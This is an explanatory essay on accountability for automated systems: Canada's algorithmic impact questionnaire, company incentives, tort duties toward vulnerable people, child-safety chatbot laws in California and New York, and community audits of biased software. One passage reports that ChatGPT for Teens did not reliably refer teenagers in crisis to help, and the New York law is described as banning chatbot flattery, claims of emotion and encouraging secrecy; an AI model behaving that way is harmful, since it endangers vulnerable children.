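From Level II upwards, an expert must also review the system, and at Level IV at least two experts must. The expert can be an academic, but can also be a government employee or a contractor the department pays.

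Suppose a department plans a program to decide benefit claims, and its answers add up to 90 risk points. That is 53% of 169, so the system is at Level III and a person must make each final decision. If the department also reports enough precautions, such as an audit trail and a process for appeals, the score becomes

90 × 0.85 = 76.5

This is 45% of the maximum, so the system drops to Level II and the program is allowed to decide claims on its own. The precautions may be good, but the department reports them itself.

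Not knowing an answer can have the same effect, because the instructions tell officials to select the option with the lowest score when they don't know. This is cautious for questions about precautions, since the department gets no credit for something it can't confirm, but for questions about risk it makes the system look safer. If the benefits department had no precautions to report but didn't know the answers to two risk questions worth three points each, it would score 84, just under 50%, and the system would again be at Level II.

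The weights are also debatable. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for effects on people's rights, health, income and so on. A system with the worst answers about those effects and about the type of decision, but the best answers everywhere else, would score 60 points, or 36%, which puts it at Level II. A real system that did so much damage would probably score badly elsewhere too, but officials and the public should not read the level as a measure of how much harm a person could suffer.

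On the Canadian questionnaire, departments state whether a project needs new legal authority, and the directive requires them to consult their lawyers from the start. These requirements might not have stopped Robodebt, because the Australian officials who left the legal problem out of the Cabinet proposal could have left it out of a questionnaire too. But a published answer that no new authority was needed would have given welfare lawyers a specific claim to challenge in the scheme's first months.

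### What departments published and who checked

Early compliance was poor. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. The Department of National Defence had skipped the assessment for software meant to make its hiring more diverse, on the grounds that the software did not make the final decision about a candidate. This justification was weak, because the directive's definition of an automated system includes technology that only assists a person's judgement.

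Western News (2024) reported that 18 assessments had been published by April 2024, five years after the directive took effect. In *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), the World Privacy Forum, a research group, counted 22 by August, nearly half of them concerning the immigration department.

Nobody outside the government can easily tell how many assessments there should have been, which is the same null compliance problem as in New York City. Canada published its first register of federal AI systems in November 2025, and Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, counted 409 systems in 42 institutions. A total of 22 assessments is small next to 409, but many of those systems didn't need one. About 86% are for internal use, which leaves about 57. Some of the internal ones may still help staff decide about members of the public and so need one, and some of the 57 may only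 answer questions on a website and not need one. The register also includes systems still in development. And the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* refers to systems that departments developed or bought after April 1, 2020, so older ones may not be covered.

The number has probably risen since 2024. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting NIST's risk framework to Canada, gives June 24, 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply. But according to the OECD, the government built its register not only from assessments but also from answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests, which suggests that the assessments alone gave a very incomplete picture of federal AI.

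The secretariat's own Office of the Chief Information Officer oversees compliance, maintains the questionnaire and helps departments answer it. The office is separate from the department that fills in the form, so Canada has a forum of sorts. The Treasury Board can impose any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows, and at Level IV it must approve the system before use. But the office and the department belong to the same government, and the office may be reluctant to condemn an answer it advised on. The Data & Society report concluded in 2021 that a self-reported survey could not serve as a forum.

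People affected by a decision get less from the directive, which requires departments to tell them about any existing way to challenge the decision but does not create a new one. Das and colleagues similarly conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". It describes what each system can do but mostly leaves out how staff use their discretion and handle the system's uncertainty. A claimant would need both kinds of information to argue that an official had simply accepted the system's answer.

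The published assessments have still been useful. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer who reads them to understand the systems behind decisions about his clients, such as whether they may work or have to live apart from a spouse. He already had access to courts and tribunals, and the assessments helped him ask better questions there.

The government has also corrected some of the directive's faults. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation draft, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, noted that departments did not have to release the results of expert reviews and that it was unclear when they had to release their assessments. By 2024, the directive required departments to publish both before putting a system into use.

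These requirements mostly do not apply to private companies. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a legal guide, explains that Canada's proposed AI law lapsed before the 2025 election and that a privacy bill introduced in June 2026 deliberately leaves AI out, apart from some duties concerning automated decisions. A vendor that sells software to the government must let officials inspect and test it, but the directive does not apply when the vendor sells the same software to a bank.

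### What to expect from companies

Companies also have stronger reasons than government departments to avoid a candid assessment. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, starts from the problem that only a system's developers have the information and expertise to assess it. A law that requires assessments must therefore give developers some discretion and rely on their cooperation. Selbst expects the profit motive and the wish to avoid liability to influence how developers use that discretion.

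Suppose an engineer at the company that sold the eye-screening program wants to write in the assessment that cataracts may cause the program to miss disease. Investigating this could delay the launch by months, and the sentence could help an injured patient prove that the company had foreseen the danger. The company's lawyers may prefer a vaguer sentence, or no investigation at all. Metcalf and colleagues also note that a company may benefit from not knowing about a danger, because it can be liable for ignoring one it knows about.

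Selbst separates two aims of impact assessment. The first is to make developers consider a system's social effects early, while they can still change the design. Concerns about profit and liability will weaken this first aim, at least in the short term. The second is to create records that help officials make better policy later, which doesn't require every company to comply fully. If 40 vendors of hiring software file assessments and only ten admit that they have no data on applicants' ages, a regulator still learns to ask the other 30 about it. Selbst thinks assessments could in time contribute to a culture of accountability in the industry, and companies would then keep documenting their systems with less enforcement.

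The second aim seems more realistic, though the same lawyers will edit the records. Companies that admit a problem are also likely to be the more careful ones, so officials would underestimate how common the problem is. A legislature could encourage candour by keeping assessments confidential or barring their use in court, but then the injured patient would lose her best evidence. Canada's experience offers Selbst some support, because a lawyer and a government review both learned from an imperfect system. But federal departments have no competitors or shareholders, so companies may well do worse.

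Some critics think that assessments can do harm by making a project look properly considered when its backers have already chosen it. Watkins and colleagues cite two studies of environmental assessment. Serge Taylor's 1984 study is about how the American process made development projects easier to carry out, although it was meant to balance them against environmental interests. Michael Goldman's 2005 study describes how the World Bank used assessments to "greenwash" exploitative projects in poorer countries. The Scottish Government's literature review, *Impact assessment in governments*, reports that officials in several European countries tended to start assessments of new regulations late, and that assessments are often minimal. If a department has already signed a contract for a system when an assessor recommends a different one, following the recommendation would waste money.

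Selbst and these critics both expect assessments to have weak effects on the original decision. They disagree about whether a weak assessment is better than none, and the answer probably depends on whether anyone was likely to stop the system. A company usually needs nobody's permission to buy hiring software, so a weak assessment gives it little it didn't already have and leaves a record for later investigators. But if a city council is about to vote on facial recognition for its police, a reassuring assessment could persuade the last few doubtful members to approve it.

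Canada could provide better evidence on this question. Departments are supposed to complete the questionnaire twice, once when they begin designing a system and again before they use it, but they have to publish only the final version. If an official abandons a project after seeing the first score, no published assessment shows it. If departments published both versions, outsiders could count the abandoned projects and see what had changed in the others.

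## Rewriting standards around harmed and vulnerable people

Canada's questionnaire scores effects on rights, health and income because the officials who wrote it thought of those effects. Anyone who writes a standard can include only the harms they think of. The developers of the eye-screening program measure its accuracy on labelled images because they have the images and know how to score them. They have no score for a patient who gives up driving after a false alarm, or for one who can't read the letter calling her back. An internal audit of the kind Raji and colleagues designed would not add those harms unless the company's declared principles already covered them.

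Some researchers therefore argue that the people a system may harm should help decide what a standard measures. Courts have done something similar in cases about workers and patients, and legislators are now trying to do so for children who use chatbots.

### When the measure drifts away from the harm

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes harms, which happen to people, from impacts, which are measures that assessors and officials have agreed to use in place of harms. These measures usually compare the project with what would have happened without it. For example, an environmental assessment estimates how much a project will increase a pollutant in a river, but doesn't directly count the people downstream who may fall ill, lose their crops or stop swimming.

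Officials need such measures, because harms differ from person to person and nobody could compare two projects without common units. But a project can stay within the agreed limit and still hurt people. For example, regulators once permitted levels of lead exposure that researchers later linked to cognitive and behavioural problems in children.

The consultants who assessed Facebook's role in Myanmar followed the accepted method for assessing human rights impacts. One impact they listed was that Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts that incited violence. Their report mentioned genocide only twice, once when discussing military officials Facebook had already removed and once when discussing help the company could give victims. According to Metcalf and colleagues, it did not mention the refugee crisis.

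A child-protection program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a similar problem. Staff used it to help decide which reports of abuse to investigate. It predicted whether somebody would report the child again if the county did nothing, and whether the county would put the child in foster care if it did investigate. Neither event is abuse, so the program could predict both perfectly and still be wrong about which children were at risk. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks points out that such a program misses abuse that nobody reports. It also learns from past decisions, so if people report some families more readily than others, the program will rate those families as more dangerous.

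Assessors also tend to find the harms they have tools for. Computer scientists have many ways to measure whether a program treats the groups named in US employment discrimination law differently, but far fewer ways to measure other harms. Metcalf and colleagues would bring in other experts, such as ethnographers who study how people live with a system, and the people affected, who often know the harms best and have worked out how to avoid some of them. They say the people affected should be paid for taking part. A company knows its system but may define compliance to suit itself. Outside investigators can find harm but rarely see the design, and regulators often have little contact with affected communities.

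### A standard for the worst-served group

The hospital could begin with figures it already has. Its program gave wrong results to 600 of 10,000 patients. Suppose the hospital sorts those errors by ethnic group and finds 160 among the 1,000 patients from one minority, whose eyes rarely appeared in the training images, and 440 among the other 9,000 patients.

Accuracy for the minority: 1 − 160 / 1,000 = 84%

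Accuracy for everyone else: 1 − 440 / 9,000 = 95.1%

The vendor has met its guarantee of 94% accuracy overall, but a patient from the minority is more than three times as likely as other patients to get a wrong result.

Suppose the vendor can afford to remove 100 errors, either by improving the program for the majority or by collecting more images from the minority.

| | Errors among the 1,000 | Errors among the 9,000 | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for the minority |
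|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Today | 160 | 440 | 94% | 84% |
| Improved for the majority | 160 | 340 | 95% | 84% |
| Improved for the minority | 60 | 440 | 95% | 94% |

If the standard concerns only overall accuracy, the two improvements are equally good and the vendor will choose the cheaper one. That is probably the first improvement, since the vendor already has plenty of images from the majority. If the standard requires 94% accuracy in every group, the program fails today and only the second improvement makes it pass.

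Requiring a minimum accuracy for every group is better than requiring equal accuracy, because the vendor could meet an equality rule by making the program less accurate for the majority. But the vendor could meet the minimum by telling hospitals not to use the program on the minority. Those patients would then get no wrong results from it, but they might not be screened at all.

The group's accuracy is still an average. It doesn't separate missed disease from false alarms or show how errors are spread within the group. If 40 of the 60 remaining errors fell on the 100 oldest members, the program would be 60% accurate for them and 98% accurate for the other 900. The hospital can divide its patients further, but the figures soon become unreliable as the groups get smaller. If the program makes four errors among 25 people, its true error rate for people like them could be from about 5% to 35%.

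Accuracy figures also count every missed case of disease equally. A patient who has already lost one eye could go blind because of an error that would leave someone else with one good eye. There may be too few patients like her to show up in the figures.

### The worker with one eye

*Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950) concerned such a person. Paris worked in a London council's garage, and the council knew he could see with only one eye. The council gave goggles to welders and tool grinders but not to garage hands. While he was hammering at a rusted bolt, a chip of metal flew into his good eye and blinded him. The House of Lords held that the council should have given him goggles, even if it did not owe them to a colleague with two good eyes. A chip was no more likely to hit Paris than anyone else, but losing an eye would harm him far more. In the Hand formula, P stays the same and L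 rises, so a precaution that costs too much for the whole workforce can be reasonable for one man.

The UK Supreme Court made a different change in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the case in which it stopped letting doctors' custom decide which risks patients hear about. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and was expecting a large baby. In such births, the baby's shoulders get stuck 9–10% of the time. Her doctor did not tell her this because serious injury was rare and the doctor believed that most women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and the baby was born with severe disabilities.

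Under the Bolam test, the doctor could have defended her silence by showing that other responsible doctors would have kept silent too. The Supreme Court asked instead whether a reasonable person in the patient's position would think the risk significant, or whether the doctor should have realised that this particular patient would. Montgomery received £5.25 million. The change applied only to what doctors must disclose, and courts still generally use the Bolam test for diagnosis and treatment.

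If a similar rule applied to the screening program, the vendor could not defend its patient leaflet by showing that every other vendor prints only the overall accuracy. A patient from the minority would surely want to know that the accuracy for people like her is 84%.

The comparison is weaker where the two sides never meet. The council knew about Paris's eye, and Montgomery's doctor could ask what mattered to her. A vendor that sells to 300 hospitals doesn't know the individual patients or their vulnerabilities. *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964) partly addresses this problem. Workmen digging a trench in a London pavement had laid a long hammer across the approach as a warning, which was enough for sighted people. Haley, who was blind, tripped over it, and the fall left him deaf. The board had never met him, but the House of Lords held it liable because about one person in 500 was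 blind, and the board should have expected some of them to walk there alone.

A vendor may owe care to a kind of patient it has never encountered, as long as it should expect such patients to exist. It can't adjust the program to each person, but it can warn hospitals to send anyone with only one good eye straight to a specialist.

A chatbot company may know much more about a user than the council knew about Paris, because some users tell the chatbot how old they are, what illnesses they have or that they want to die. But if the company owes extra care only to users it knows are vulnerable, it has a reason not to find out who is. It could avoid extra duties towards children by never asking users their age.

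### A duty of care towards children who use chatbots

Eight in ten British children now use AI chatbots, compared with about two-thirds of adults, according to *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Designers who picture the typical user as an adult may therefore be wrong. Ofcom also found that both children and adults turn to chatbots for companionship.

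California has made it harder for companies to avoid finding out which users are children. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which covers companion chatbots. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that an operator must either determine each user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone. Many other states' laws protect a child only if the operator is aware, or ought to be aware, that it is dealing with one. California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, such as keeping up a relationship over many conversations, so the law probably also covers some general-purpose chatbots.

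From July 2027, an operator that admits children must

- assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, including severe psychological harm and intrusions on privacy;
- publish a policy explaining how the design prevents such harms;
- direct children in crisis to help;
- turn off some features by default, such as push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations.

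An independent auditor must also check compliance. An operator can avoid most of these duties by keeping children out, much as the screening vendor could avoid its own by excluding the minority.

New York's legislators listed the dangerous behaviour themselves. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes a law, signed on October 28, that forbids a dozen features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18. For example, the chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person with emotions, use flattery or encourage secrecy. The state attorney general can sue, and the penalties could include damages, destruction of data and closure of the chatbot. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, which leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

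The two states' approaches have opposite weaknesses. An operator in California looks for risks in its own product, so it may miss those it can't measure or doesn't want to. New York's list doesn't depend on the company's honesty, but it may leave out ways a chatbot could harm a child that legislators didn't think of.

A general duty of care would cover reasonably foreseeable harms even if no rule listed them. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on Congress to impose this duty on chatbot companies and to require them to test their products' safety for minors and publish the results. No federal law specifically requires a chatbot company to test for harm to children, and companies can withdraw voluntary safeguards. The group cites a review by Common Sense Media, a children's watchdog, which found that ChatGPT for Teens did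 not reliably refer teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The group argues that OpenAI would probably have caught this if the law had required risk assessments and a duty of care. That is possible, but a company required to assess risks could still run a poor test or interpret the results in its own favor.

Congress has been debating such a duty mostly for social media. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) compares two versions of the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate version would give platforms a duty of care to prevent harms to minors, including eating disorders, depression and compulsive use. The House version would require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" for a shorter list of harms, such as sexual exploitation and threats of violence. A platform might satisfy the House version with good paperwork, as employers did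 with their grievance procedures. Several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Critics of the Senate version say that platforms would remove large amounts of lawful speech to protect themselves, and that the duty would violate the First Amendment.

The House passed its package in June 2026. A Senate committee unanimously approved the stricter version in August, but lawmakers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Like the liability bills, both versions will lapse in January unless they become law.

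Some opponents think legislators are protecting children from the wrong things. Ambrose (2026), in the think tank report *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, accepts that recent suicides show a need for rules. But Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, restrictions on content and bans for minors, because they inconvenience adults and cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose would rather let parents mark a device as a child's, give them better controls and encourage industry standards. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to relying on parental controls, which a Senate bill emphasises. Parental controls also do little for a child whose parents don't know which chatbot she uses.

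Under industry standards, companies would again do much of the drafting, and they already help write the laws. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to word state safety rules to exempt some key products. Children seldom get a similar chance to influence the wording.

### When communities ran the audits

Researchers once gave people who suffered discrimination a large part in measuring it. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces this history in the United States, drawing on Cherry and Bendick. In the 1940s and 1950s, civic groups surveyed race relations in their own towns, with training and support from researchers. With few civil rights laws to rely on, the groups used the findings to persuade people, and sometimes discussed them with the businesses they had studied. In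 the 1970s, the federal housing department paid for large audits in which local groups and researchers sent people to look for homes. These audits showed widespread discrimination against Black renters and buyers and influenced federal policy.

Academics later preferred to use invented applicants. In one famous study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with made-up CVs, and those with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks than similar ones with Black-sounding names. A few researchers could run such a study on a large scale and control the details. But they no longer needed to involve anyone from the communities concerned, and universities did little to reward slow, expensive partnerships with those communities.

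The newer method was more rigorous, but it showed less of what applicants go through. Of the more than 100 hiring studies in one review, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, although a lot of discrimination occurs after the callback. Many studies also sent different applicants to different employers, so they could show that employers discriminated on average but not which ones did, a result Cherry and Bendick call "villainy without villains". Such a result is much more useful to a social scientist than to a rejected applicant who wants to complain.

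Auditors of algorithms usually test a particular system, so they can name the company responsible. Vecchione and colleagues advise them to test it as people actually use it. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face-recognition software, the program wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had not used the 99% confidence threshold that the company recommends for public safety. The ACLU replied that it had used the default setting of 80%, which police officers might well leave unchanged.

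Auditors should also disclose whose data they tested, since a program that works well on one population may fail on another. The people affected can help by reporting suspicious results, because auditors working alone may never think to test the cases that matter. Auditors can then test those results systematically. The reports alone would give a distorted sample, since people who have had a bad experience are more likely to come forward.

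### Whether taking part changes a system

In two well-known cases, people tested a system that worked badly for them, and companies then changed it. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, who is Black, found that face-analysis software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women 21% to 35% of the time and lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time.

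Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later. For darker-skinned women, IBM's error rate had fallen from 34.7% to 17.0%, and Microsoft's from 20.8% to 1.5%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. Metcalf and colleagues take this as a sign that outside audits can pressure companies. It is fairly good evidence, although nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos the year before, so they may have improved too. The companies could also have tuned their programs to a test they knew about. People who object to the police scanning faces at all would not see a lower error rate as a remedy.

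The second case began in 2020, when a student posted pictures on Twitter to show that Zoom's virtual background kept removing a Black colleague's head. Twitter's own software repeatedly cropped the previews to show white faces. Other users ran their own tests and got similar results. Twitter had already audited the software internally for bias, but after the posts it said it would revisit the software and give users more control over previews.

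A public complaint can also be mistaken, or concern something lawful. In 2019 the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote that Apple's credit card had given him a limit 20 times his wife's, although they shared their assets. Many others, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, reported similar experiences. New York's financial regulator investigated and cleared Apple of wrongdoing. A poorer and less famous couple might not have got an investigation.

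Companies sometimes invite people to help set standards before there is a scandal. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The experimental model it trained on the results showed less social bias than a comparison model and performed about as well on other tests. Anthropic later added one of the principles, on respect for disability rights, to those it used for its public models. The public's input therefore changed a product, but the company decided how much. The participants were also meant to represent the general public and were not people a chatbot had harmed.

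These examples show that participation can work, but not how often it does, because failures get less attention than successes like that of the student who embarrassed Twitter. Few people would hear about a hospital that consulted its patients and changed nothing.

### Who speaks for a group and who decides

A company that wants to consult children has to decide whether to ask them or their parents. The UK government asked both about social media in spring 2026. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026), nine in ten parents supported a ban for under-16s, and two-thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should not be allowed on at least some platforms. These figures measure different things, because a teenager who wanted to ban only one app would count towards the two-thirds but might oppose the broad ban that the government chose. Organisations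 that speak for adults can have the same problem. A charity for blind people, for instance, may know a lot about missed disease and little about patients who are frightened by false alarms.

Consultation may also give people no power. Adams and colleagues found that 126 of 135 governments had made some commitment to responsible AI, but only 28 countries had set up independent oversight bodies. The hospital could meet with patients from the minority and still keep its 94% overall standard. It could instead agree that, if accuracy in any group fell below the minimum, it would not renew the vendor's contract without the consent of a patients' panel. The panel would then be part of a forum that could impose a consequence. It would also need access to the data and an expert to interpret them. However, it might block a program that helps most patients.

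Protecting the worst-served group can leave more people unprotected overall. Suppose $500,000 would remove either 100 errors among the minority or 150 among everyone else. At $10,000 an error, the first option averts $1 million of loss and the second $1.5 million. The Hand formula would justify either expense, but a hospital that could afford only one would avert more loss by choosing the second. The minimum for every group requires the first, so 50 more people get a wrong result. Defenders of the minimum can answer that patients from the minority already face more than three times the risk, and that an error may harm them more if they find it harder to get a second opinion. More data could show whether errors do harm them more, but not how many extra errors among the majority are acceptable for the sake of fairness.

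Vulnerable people can also want opposite things. A more sensitive program would miss fewer diseases but raise more false alarms. The patient with one good eye would probably want it, whereas a frail care-home resident might dread another trip to hospital. Adam's Law deals with a similar conflict among children. If a child seems to be at imminent risk of suicide, the operator must either alert a parent linked to the account or let the child contact a crisis line directly. The law lets the operator choose, although some children would be safer if a parent knew and others are afraid of their parents.

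Even a well-chosen panel can't warn about a harm that nobody has imagined. Metcalf and colleagues describe an "assessor's regress". Assessors consider an assessment adequate if it detects the possible harms, but they learn what those harms are by doing an assessment, so they can never be certain they have found them all. Metcalf and colleagues answer that a legitimate forum, including affected people and various experts, has to agree on when the search has gone far enough. The work can then proceed, but the forum may still have missed a harm. An operator can reduce this danger by collecting complaints after release and revising the standard, as users in effect made Twitter do. Strict liability can then help people who were hurt before anybody noticed the harm.

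### Enforcing a better standard

If the hospital adopts a minimum accuracy of 94% for every group but doesn't record its patients' ethnicity, nobody can tell whether the program meets it. The applicants' expert in the Workday case could not analyse age for the same reason. If the hospital keeps those records and finds an accuracy of 84%, the patients still need someone who can see that figure and make the hospital fix the program or stop using it.

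Specific legal duties to protect children online have applied in Britain since July 2025. Ofcom said in October 2026 that they had so far not "significantly" changed the number of children harmed by social media, according to *Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK* (William, 2026). Fifteen months is a short time, and the poor result could reflect badly chosen duties, slow enforcement or both. New York's attorney general can start enforcing the state's chatbot law on January 1, 2027, but will first have to find out what a chatbot told a child in a private conversation.
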